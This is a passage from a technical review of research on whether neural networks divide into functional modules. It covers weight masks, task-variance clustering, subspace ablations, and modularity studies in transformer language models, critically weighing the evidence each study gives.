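*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find. Nainani trained MLPs on MNIST in five ways, then looked for neurons that detect circles and neurons that detect straight lines. He compared images of 8 with images of 3 to find the circle detectors, and 4 with 9 to find the line detectors. In each comparison, he copied activations from images of the first digit into the network while it processed images of the second, and kept the neurons that did most to restore the original output. The output gap in the table is the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's.

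| Training | Circles: output gap | Lines: output gap | Connections absent from the circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary L1 penalty. The full method did better than L1 on circles, but on lines the difference of 0.05 is much smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.3 in each figure. The full method's circuits were about a third the size of those from L1 alone, but took 94 seconds to find, compared with 94 to 95 for the other methods. Nainani did not test whether the circle and line detectors were in different modules, so the study is better evidence for sparse training than for a link between modules and functions.

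### Separating activity before wiring

In the two-bit memory networks described earlier, the penalty on shared information instead separates what the groups do, and their wiring may or may not separate as well. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025), the published version of that study, gives the full results.

Mutual information between two groups of neurons is hard to calculate directly, so Tomoda and colleagues trained a second network, T, to estimate it. T receives the activity of both groups and produces one number. Its training maximizes

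$$\hat I=\text{mean of }T\text{ on real pairs}-\ln\left(\text{mean of }e^{T}\text{ on shuffled pairs}\right)$$

A real pair contains activity from the same moment, while a shuffled pair combines activity from different moments. If the groups are independent, the two kinds of pair look alike and Î stays near zero. The main network trains to lower Î while doing its task, taking one step for every 20 the estimator takes. Its training objective also includes an L2 penalty.

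All 20 memory networks with the information penalty learned the task, as did all 20 without it. The penalty raised the Q of the correlations between neurons from −0.02 to 0.30, out of a possible 0.5. The Q of the weights reached only 0.11 on average and stayed below 0.1 in half of the runs.

In the example that Tomoda and colleagues published from those runs, one group handled both bits and the other carried little besides random noise. This doesn't fit their description of the runs as functional separation without structural separation. The arrangement satisfies the penalty because noise shares no information with anything, so low shared information doesn't prove that both groups have a function.

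In the runs where both kinds of separation developed, the correlations separated within the first 300 training steps, and the weights followed more slowly. The evidence for this order from the memory task is biased, because Tomoda and colleagues analysed only the ten runs in which the wiring separated. But they found the same order when they averaged all 20 runs of a second task, in which networks received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to reconstruct each one.

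Removing the L2 penalty in the chaotic-signal task gives better evidence about cause than the order does:

| Training | Q of correlations | Q of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Information penalty and L2 penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Information penalty only | 0.380 | 0.013 |

Without the L2 penalty, functional separation was just as strong but structural separation almost disappeared, so functional separation did not depend on separate wiring. Structural separation also depended on the information penalty, since the Q of the weights was about zero (−0.005) without it.

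One mechanism would explain both the order and the role of the L2 penalty. Once two groups of neurons perform unrelated functions, the connections between them contribute little to the task. Under gradient descent with step size η, an L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies a weight that receives no other gradient by (1 − ηλ) at every step, so the weight gradually shrinks toward zero. Without the penalty, the weight stays close to its random starting value. On this account, separate functions lead to separate wiring only if training also removes connections that are no longer useful. The experiment fits this account but does not prove it, because the information penalty may also weaken the cross-connections directly.

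The experiments of Golechha and colleagues are also consistent with this, since separating the wiring did not make the functions more distinct. If this holds in ordinary training, clusters found from weights should match functions best in networks where training or pruning has removed unused connections.

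## Starting from known functions and looking for the parts that carry them

In the tests described so far, researchers start from a group of neurons and try to find out what it does. Other researchers start from a function, such as adding two numbers, and look for the parts of the network that carry it. These parts can be groups of neurons, but they can also be individual weights, or directions in a layer's activity that each mix many neurons.

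### Switching off single weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch. Switch i is on with probability σ(l_i), where l_i is an adjustable number and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. All the switches start at 0.9.
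3. Train the numbers l_i, and nothing else, on examples of the sub-task.
4. Keep the weights whose switches end with a probability above one half, and remove the others.

Step 3 minimizes

$$L_{\text{sub-task}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every switch towards off, so only the weights that the sub-task needs should stay on. The final list of weights to keep is called a mask. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and keeps the rest, which is a lesion that targets weights chosen for their function.

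Removing weights can sometimes give a network an ability it did not have, even if its weights are random. Csordás and colleagues therefore masked only the early layers or only the late ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in most cases, which suggests that the masked layers still performed their original function.

They used two arithmetic tasks, both modulo 100. In one, the network either added or multiplied two numbers, depending on an extra input. In the other, it added two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The table shows the effect of inverting each mask in a feedforward network.

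| Task | Weights removed | Accuracy on that sub-task | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | those for multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Add two pairs | those for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Add two pairs | those for pair 2 | 21% | 92% |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks use different weights for different functions but do not reuse the same weights when a function occurs twice.

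The evidence for specialization is mixed. With only the addition weights left, the network got every addition right and every multiplication wrong, so multiplication needs weights that addition does not. But removing the multiplication weights also ruined addition. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing either operation's weights ruined both operations.

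The evidence against reuse is much clearer. The network could have used the same hidden weights for both pairs of numbers, but it learned addition separately for each pair. In the LSTM, removing the weights for one pair left accuracy on the other at 99 to 100 per cent. To check that the method could detect reuse, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the pairs. The masks for the two pairs then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

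Two copies of addition were therefore more distinct, by the standard of double dissociation, than addition and multiplication. Weight sharing between two sub-tasks depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. Clusters based on wiring also group neurons by shared connections, so they could separate two parts of a network that do the same thing to different inputs.

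A mask also does not show that only its weights can perform the function. When Csordás and colleagues left the first and last layers intact and inverted the masks only in the hidden layers, the feedforward network still scored about 90 per cent on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights they had removed. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition, which would act like the backup components that hide the effects of ordinary lesions.

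### Weights for a single class

Csordás and colleagues also trained masks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, leaving one class out of the training data for the masks. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small CNN and by almost 100 per cent in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. When Hod and colleagues lesioned clusters, the damage was usually spread more evenly across classes than when they lesioned random neurons. Image classifiers may therefore contain parts that serve one class, but those parts would be sets of weights that cut across the clusters.

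The method probably overstates how exclusive these weights are. Mask training includes no examples of the missing class, so never predicting that class can only improve the network's results. The mask may therefore switch off weights that push the network towards predicting the missing class, even if they also help a little with other classes.

Because of results like these, Csordás and colleagues consider whole neurons too coarse a unit. They argue that the weights do the computing and that neurons can be seen as mere "wires" that carry the results. The same neuron can take part in addition through some of its weights and in multiplication through others. Clustering assigns each neuron to a single group, whereas masks can assign some of a neuron's weights to one function and some to another.

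### Clusters defined by tasks

But whole neurons can sometimes be grouped by function. In 2019, neuroscientists at New York University and elsewhere trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They measured how much each neuron's activity varied between stimuli in each task, which they called task variance. They then used k-means to group neurons with similar task variances and found about 15 clusters in one network.

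Lesions confirmed that some of these clusters had distinct functions. Two of the tasks used the same two types of stimuli, but in each task the network had to attend to a different type and ignore the other. Removing one cluster made the network fail the first of these tasks, and removing another made it fail the second. Removing a third cluster impaired all the decision tasks.

Clustering by weights might have missed these groups. The first two groups strongly inhibited each other, so they would be strongly connected in a weight graph, which ignores signs. Neurons in the same task-variance cluster could also have quite different incoming and outgoing weights because they preferred different directions.

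The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. Most of those with softplus or ReLU, whose outputs are never negative and have no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, had only two, the fewest the method allowed. Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1.

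As an explanation, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) proposes that computations that might interfere with one another need to use perpendicular directions of activity. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding up the products gives zero. If no activation can be negative, this happens only when no neuron is active in both patterns, so the computations end up in separate neurons. Softplus activations are always above zero, so with softplus the separation is only approximate. With tanh, negative products can cancel positive ones, so two perpendicular patterns can use all the same neurons.

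The explanation fits the results for ordinary tanh better than those for the version without negative values, which should also have produced separate neurons. Driscoll and colleagues did find that neurons were more selective in all their networks with non-negative activations. They penalized high activity during training, which is part of their explanation and may account for some of the difference.

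Driscoll and colleagues also found that the clusters in a softplus network corresponded more to steps shared by several tasks than to whole tasks. Removing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response, and removing another impaired the tasks that required responding in the opposite direction. In tanh networks, the same steps produced similar patterns of activity, although the neurons did not form clusters. They conclude that the clusters exist there too but do not line up with neurons. They matched clusters to steps only approximately, since the cut-off between clusters is arbitrary and they sometimes had to remove two clusters together.

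Task variance is still used. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applied it to networks trained on five tasks and found one cluster that was active in all of them and others that specialized in one or two. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports related evidence from two brain areas, where neurons' responses were more clustered than random mixing would produce.

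### Two functions on two neurons

A layer of two neurons is enough to show how functions can be separate when neurons are not. Suppose that the layer has to pass on two independent signals, s and t, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. It could use neuron 1 for s and neuron 2 for t. Rotating that arrangement by 45 degrees gives

$$n_1=\frac{s-t}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{s+t}{\sqrt2}$$

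The next layer can still recover both signals exactly, since s is (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and t is (n₂ − n₁)/√2. But each neuron now carries equal amounts of both.

If neuron 1 is set to zero, the next layer gets (s + t)/2 for both signals, so each signal is halved and mixed with half of the other. Removing a diagonal direction instead can eliminate one signal without changing the other. Subtracting the average of the two activations from each neuron removes s, which the neurons share, and leaves t unchanged. Replacing both activations with their average removes t and keeps s.

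| Removed | Mean squared error in s | Mean squared error in t |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the neurons have in common | 1 | 0 |
| The difference between the neurons | 0 | 1 |

Lesions of neurons suggest that the two functions are completely mixed, while lesions of directions give a perfect double dissociation.

After the rotation, a weight graph also no longer shows the two functions. Before it, the network consists of two unconnected chains, one for each signal, with an n-cut of 0 and a Q of 0.5. After it, all eight weights have the same size, the lowest n-cut of any two-way split is 1, and that split has a Q of 0. The network computes the same thing in both cases because its neurons are linear. A nonlinear activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer usually changes what the network computes. The weight masks of Csordás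 and colleagues could still separate the signals in the rotated network, because four of the eight weights are used only for s and the other four only for t.

A rotation isolates both signals only if they use perpendicular directions. Suppose that s affects neuron 1 alone and t affects both neurons equally. Removing s without disturbing t requires removing neuron 1's own direction, while removing t without disturbing s requires removing the diagonal. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can isolate both signals. A general linear map can, because its directions can meet at any angle.

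### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues turn these possibilities into a hierarchy. Each level multiplies a layer's activity h by a matrix Q and divides the result into three blocks:

$$Qh=\left[z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}}\right]$$

The first block should carry function A, the second function B, and the third everything else. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

- At the level of *neurons*, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
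- At the level of *rotations*, Q can turn the activity but must preserve lengths and angles.
- At the level of *linear maps*, Q can be any matrix that one can invert, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

Every reordering is also allowed at the second level, and everything allowed at the second level is also allowed at the third.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q so that a simple readout can produce the right answers to task A from z_A alone and to task B from z_B alone. They then run the network on new trials. At every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero and convert the result back into neural activity. The double-dissociation index is

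$$\max\left(\min(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)-\max(\Delta'_A,\Delta'_B),\;0\right)$$

Here Δ_A is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task A's own block (the intended effect), and Δ′_A is the drop on task A after removing the other block (the side effect). The index compares the smaller of the two intended effects with the larger of the two side effects, so a strong intended effect on one task cannot make up for a failed one on the other. It is zero whenever the larger side effect equals or exceeds the smaller intended effect.

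One test used tanh networks that received noisy evidence about motion and about colour, along with a signal telling them which to report. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the average accuracies in ten networks with a general linear map:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
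| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops in accuracy are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The index could hardly exceed 0.37 here, because guessing keeps accuracy from falling further. Neither groups of neurons nor rotations gave an index much above zero. The last row shows that the remaining activity also matters, but about equally for both tasks.

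The main test is the earlier comparison of two unrelated tasks, using networks trained on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 work. The table also includes the results for rotations.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, assigned by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

These results support the idea that tanh networks have separate functions that do not line up with neurons. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of neurons had more than three times as much variance in one task as in the other, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. Removing even those 30 per cent did too much damage to the wrong task.

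Searching harder does not fully explain the gain from rotation, since the search for a better assignment of neurons, mentioned earlier, reached only 0.08 in the tanh networks. In the softplus networks, the general linear map scored slightly below the rotation, even though every rotation is also a linear map. This can happen because training does not directly maximize the index, so the published figures may be lower than the best possible at each level.

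### Vision and language models

In image models, Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for content (the scene in a picture) and style (such as its colours and texture). They trained Q on photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings. Q learned to place pictures of the same scene close together in one block and pictures in the same style close together in the other.

The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles. For each picture, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the number of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by the number in the content block. The content ratio is defined the same way for scenes. A ratio of 1 means the blocks do not differ.

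| Model | Style ratio: neurons | Style ratio: linear map | Content ratio: neurons | Content ratio: linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.1 | 16.1 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| VGG-16 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

In Swin-Base, an image transformer, rotations gave intermediate ratios of 7.2 and 2.6. Most of the other models showed the same progression, but every ResNet's ratios stayed close to 1 at all three levels. The ResNets may mix content and style in a way that no linear map can undo.

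For language models, the two functions were grammar and meaning. Each test sentence had paraphrases with the same meaning and other sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. The score was the right block's relative advantage over the wrong block in finding a match, so 0 means no advantage and 1 means the wrong block never found one. In GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons scored 0.00 for both grammar and meaning. Rotations scored 0.85 for grammar and 0.48 for meaning, and general linear maps scored 0.95 and 0.79.

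These tests measure retrieval. Saha and colleagues did not remove a block and measure what the model could no longer do, although the paper's abstract describes content and style, and grammar and meaning, as separating "under subspace ablation". They call removal tests a natural next step. The results show that a linear map can sort the information in a layer into two blocks, but not that the rest of the model uses the blocks for different purposes.

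Their own experiment on motion and colour shows why this matters. They found the single direction of activity that best predicted each type of evidence. These directions accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in motion and 76 per cent in colour. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on either direction, even though both carried a lot of information.

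### Whether the map creates the separation

Training a flexible map with labels might create the separation that the map is meant to reveal. This risk is greatest for general linear maps, because they can greatly magnify directions in which the activity barely varies. In some of the image experiments, the most stretched direction was magnified about 10,000 times as much as the least stretched one. Saha and colleagues also chose among versions of each map partly by how much removing its blocks harmed the intended tasks, which favoured maps with strong effects.

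They report several controls:

- *Tasks that overlap.* They tried pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.
- *Random maps.* For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they drew 100 maps that stretched the activity as unevenly as the trained map but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps.
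- *Shuffled answers.* Maps trained on shuffled answers for the same networks scored 0.010.
- *Random labels.* In the image experiments, maps trained on random content and style labels gave ratios close to 1.
- *Functions that cannot separate.* They tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category. This should fail, because the content determines the category, and it did.

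For the recurrent networks, the overlapping tasks are the most convincing control, because those maps were learned from real answers and still could not separate the tasks. The lesions also count against much of the objection. If removing a block lowers performance in new trials by 36 points on motion and 4 on colour, the network depends on that block for motion, however the researchers found the block.

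The controls are less reassuring for vision and language. Random labels fail because nothing in the activity corresponds to them. That failure doesn't show whether a model keeps content and style separate or mixes them throughout its computation in a way that a trained map can still read out. Only lesions could tell these two kinds of model apart. Saha and colleagues offer some outside evidence that the blocks are meaningful. The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas of the human brain, and the content block better predicted activity in the areas that recognize objects.

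### What a division into neurons can miss

Dividing a layer into groups of neurons is the most restrictive of the three levels. Even if the groups have no distinct functions, the functions may still be separate in directions that combine neurons from several groups. A better clustering algorithm might not help. In the tanh networks, a search that used the correct answers to both tasks found almost no useful division of neurons, so an algorithm that uses only the weights is unlikely to find one.

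Most of the networks in the founding experiments on clusters used ReLU, which should favour separate neurons for different functions if Driscoll and colleagues are right. But ReLU does not guarantee this separation. VGG-16 uses ReLU, and Hod and colleagues found that some of its clusters were unusually important. Yet its neurons could not be divided into one group for content and another for style, although a linear map separated the two fairly well.

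To find directions or masks, researchers have to name the functions in advance and supply examples of each, and the method of Saha and colleagues has so far handled only two functions at a time. An algorithm that clusters neurons by their weights needs neither named functions nor examples, which was much of its appeal for safety research.

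## Evidence from language models

Since 2023 several studies have divided transformers, the networks behind language models, into groups of neurons or larger parts. Most of these studies formed the groups from activity or by pruning, not directly from wiring. So even if the groups have distinct functions, that doesn't show that wiring predicts function.

A transformer represents each word (or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, which it updates in every layer. Attention heads bring in information from other words, and a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons then processes each word separately. Most research on groups of neurons covers only those in the feed-forward networks.

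### Neurons with similar input weights

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, came closest to repeating the founding experiments. They clustered the feed-forward neurons of Mistral 7B, a language model, and ViT-Base, an image transformer. All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so their input weights are directly comparable. Using a version of k-means that keeps clusters equal in size, they divided each layer into 128 clusters in Mistral and 96 in ViT. The technique is called MoEfication because it divides an ordinary layer into a "mixture of experts", a set of small sub-networks.

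In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for neurons that matter for a subject by comparing each neuron's average activity on that subject with its average activity on a broad collection of data. In Mistral, they removed enough of these neurons to lower accuracy on the subject by about 20 per cent. Removing the neurons for medical papers cut accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65 per cent of its original level and left accuracy on law questions at 98 per cent. But removing the neurons for philosophy papers left accuracy at 78 per cent on those papers and only 44 per cent on European Parliament proceedings.

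Pochinkov and colleagues removed the neurons associated with a subject, not whole clusters. To see whether those neurons were concentrated in particular clusters, they counted how many fell in each one and calculated a score, which is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and close to 1 if they are all in one cluster. Neurons chosen at random would score above 0.5, because some clusters would get more of them than others by chance. In a ViT layer of 3,072 neurons with 384 selected, the score would be about 0.63. They therefore compared the trained models with untrained copies. The neurons were more concentrated in the trained models, most clearly in ViT's early layers and in Mistral's early and late layers.

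This is some evidence that wiring predicts which inputs activate a neuron. It doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output, because the clusters ignore output weights and nobody disabled them to see what the model would lose. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) also groups neurons by input weights, because neurons with similar input weights tend to be active together. Since the subject neurons were chosen by their activity, some match with the clusters was likely, so the weaker match in Mistral's middle layers is more surprising.

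### Expert-like groups

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons with similar functions gather in the same experts. They used MoEfication to divide each layer of the language model T5 into 16 experts. MoEfication can group neurons by their weights or by how often they are active together, and the paper does not specify which method they used. They also studied Switch Transformer, which has 16 experts built into every second layer.

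The study tested 576 narrow abilities: 529 involved telling two senses of a word apart, 39 recognising true facts of a certain kind, and eight were tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each ability, it identified the 1 per cent of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the right answer. An expert counted as functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

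| Model | Division into experts | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5 | MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer | Random | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer | Built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

Even random groups often counted as functional for word senses, although the significance level was 0.001. The test assumes that each ability has its own independent set of neurons, but the same neuron can be among the best for many word senses, so a random group with a few such neurons passes easily. The comparison with random groups is therefore more informative than the percentages. In T5, real experts passed modestly more often than random groups for word senses and about seventeen times as often for tasks.

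To test whether T5 depends on its experts, Zhang and colleagues divided its layers more finely, into 96 experts, and ranked these by how well their neurons predicted the answers to four tasks. Adding random noise to the top 10 per cent of experts in the last four layers lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6 per cent of the experts, accuracy fell further than when they disturbed the same number of neurons chosen by individual rank. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons in an expert work together.

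The comparison did not include randomly chosen experts, so low-ranked ones might have mattered too. The damage also extended to five tasks not used in the ranking. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the top-ranked experts are important than that they are specialized.

In a more specific test on Switch Transformer, they let the model use only the functional experts for a given task, or only an equal number of other experts, in the last four layers, and then trained it briefly on 128 examples. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 74.5 per cent with the functional experts, 72.8 per cent with the others and 73.2 per cent without restrictions. The difference is small, perhaps because the extra training let the other experts partly take over the functional experts' role.

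Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and tracked which experts and neurons were best at each ability. The ranking of experts had largely settled after 15 per cent of training, and the ranking of neurons only after about 75 per cent. Rankings of random groups of neurons also settled later than the ranking of experts, so averaging over many neurons, which makes any ranking steadier, does not alone explain the difference. The broad division of labour thus seems to form before individual neurons take on their final functions. In T5, however, the groups came from the finished model, so the result does not show when its wiring became clustered.

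### Groups based on activity

The programming modules described earlier come from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They grouped neurons by activity alone. Using 7,000 texts, their algorithm sorts the neurons and the texts into K modules at the same time, so that each module has a set of neurons U_k and a set of texts S_k. It tries to maximize

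$$\bar A\times\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

Here Ā is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, measured relative to each neuron's usual level. The second factor is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where size is the number of neurons times the number of texts. It lowers the score when any module is very small. Two modules with 100 neurons and 100 texts each give a factor of 10,000, but if one has 190 of each and the other has 10, the factor falls to about 199. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to whichever module gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

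Yu and colleagues show that each module is much more active on its own texts than on the others, but the algorithm searches for modules with this property. A better test used 1,400 new texts from seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics. A simple classifier given the average activity of ten modules in the three-billion-weight model identified the right category 74 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for groups formed by k-means and the 14 per cent expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues did not compare the modules with random groups of neurons, whose average activity could also reveal something about a text.

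They did not disable any of the modules, so it is unknown whether removing one would harm its assigned function more than others.

### Groups based on pruning

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, divided three related models (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) into much larger parts. Each of their "modules" is an entire weight matrix, and every layer has seven. They linked these matrices to human cognitive skills through pruning:

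1. List 53 skills, such as working memory, planning and empathy, in four categories of cognitive function.
2. Take up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and ask ChatGPT 3.5 which skills each question requires. Let n_ij be the number of questions in dataset j that require skill i.
3. Prune the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that seem to matter least for it. Let m_jk be the share of matrix k that survives, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy.
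4. Link skill i to matrix k with strength

$$B_{ik}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,m_{jk}$$

5. Link two skills strongly if they have strong links to the same matrices, and link two matrices strongly if they have strong links to the same skills.

They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the skills into communities and compared these with the four human categories. The adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two divisions agree about whether a pair of items belongs together, was between −0.05 and 0.08. A score of 1 means identical divisions and 0 means chance agreement. A similar measure, adjusted mutual information, was between about −0.05 and 0.10. The results were similar for all three models and every amount of pruning.

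The communities therefore barely correspond to the human categories. The models may organise skills differently from people, or the method may be unable to detect how the models organise them. If the matrices kept their weights in the same proportions for every dataset, the link between any two skills would depend only on how strongly each was linked to the matrices overall. Those are exactly the links used as the chance baseline for Q, so Louvain would find only noise.

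Bhandari and colleagues also report that communities of matrices differ significantly in their skills (p < 0.05). This is weak evidence of specialization, because they had already linked the matrices by shared skills.

Retraining gave a more independent test. They matched each community to datasets that required similar skills, then trained only the matrices in that community, an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, or all of them. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy, and training the matching community was no better than training the random matrices. But each random matrix was the same type as the one it replaced and only one or two layers away, so it may have had a similar function. Retraining also shows where a model can learn a skill rather than where it already performs it, and they did not test the latter by disabling communities.

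Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Structure Function Search*, borrow the idea of structure-function coupling from neuroscience, where it means how closely the physical connections between brain regions match their joint activity. They measure which output neurons have similar activity and how this pattern differs between right and wrong answers, then prune the earlier neurons whose weights contribute least to that difference. They do not calculate a coupling score, and their method ranks individual neurons without forming clusters.

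Most of their networks were small image classifiers, but they also pruned BERT, a transformer, which they used to sort news articles by topic. Using their method to remove 70 per cent of the feed-forward neurons in three layers lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 94.3 per cent, while removing the same share at random lowered it to 94.2 per cent. Even removing 90 per cent at random left accuracy at 93.8 per cent. The task hardly depended on these neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method preserves the right ones.

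*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) also takes its method from brain research. It looks for functional networks in each layer and protects their key neurons from pruning, but leaves for future work the question of what those networks do.

### Why transformers are hard to cluster

None of these studies is known to have clustered neurons by weights alone and then disabled the clusters. Pochinkov and colleagues had weight-based clusters and a way of removing neurons, so they could have disabled clusters within single layers. Clustering a whole transformer, as researchers did with image classifiers, is harder.

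The first problem is the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each word. Each component adds its output to the list instead of replacing it. Feed-forward neurons therefore have no weights that connect them directly to one another. Neuron i adds a multiple of its output weights w_i to the stream, and a later neuron j reads the stream with its input weights r_j. The direct effect of i on j is proportional to

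$$r_j\cdot w_i$$

Using the size of this product as the strength of an edge would connect every neuron to every neuron in every other layer. Mistral 7B has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so its graph would have about 100 billion edges, far more than the model has weights.

Most of those edges could be meaningless. The stream has 4,096 numbers, and two random lists of that size, each scaled to length 1, have a dot product of about 0.012 on average, ignoring its sign. A neuron has edges to about 444,000 others, so chance overlaps alone would add up to about 5,500, while 100 real connections of strength 0.5 would add only 50. The n-cut would depend almost entirely on noise unless the analyst first removed the weak edges, and the clusters could then depend on the threshold used.

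The residual stream also lets information bypass any layer, which helps explain why BERT lost so little accuracy. Illeperuma and colleagues note that such skip connections may be a problem for their method.

Attention heads cause a different problem because the connections they make between neurons change in strength with every text, so no single edge strength describes them. A head can carry a neuron's output at one word to a neuron at another, and the strength of that connection depends on the attention weight between the two words. Leaving attention out of the graph does not solve the problem, because the heads still carry information through the network. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed enough ViT neurons to lower accuracy on a class by 80 per cent instead of 50, the damage became much less specific to that class. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, were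 still supplying too much information about the class. Bhandari and colleagues did include attention, but each of their matrices combines many heads, which may have different functions.

Even input weights can be hard to compare between neurons. In many recent models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, each feed-forward neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies their results. Two neurons can have nearly the same weights in one set but be active on different texts because their weights in the other set differ. Zhang and colleagues limited their study partly for a related reason, since the version of MoEfication they used works only with ReLU neurons.

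Many neurons seem to serve several functions. Zhang and colleagues found that the best neurons for recognising facts overlapped with the best neurons for tasks much more in trained models than in untrained ones. Yu and colleagues assign each neuron to one module as a simplification, and suggest looking afterwards for other modules it takes part in. That would help with a neuron that belongs to two groups, but not where functions occupy different directions across the same neurons, as Saha and colleagues found for grammar and meaning.
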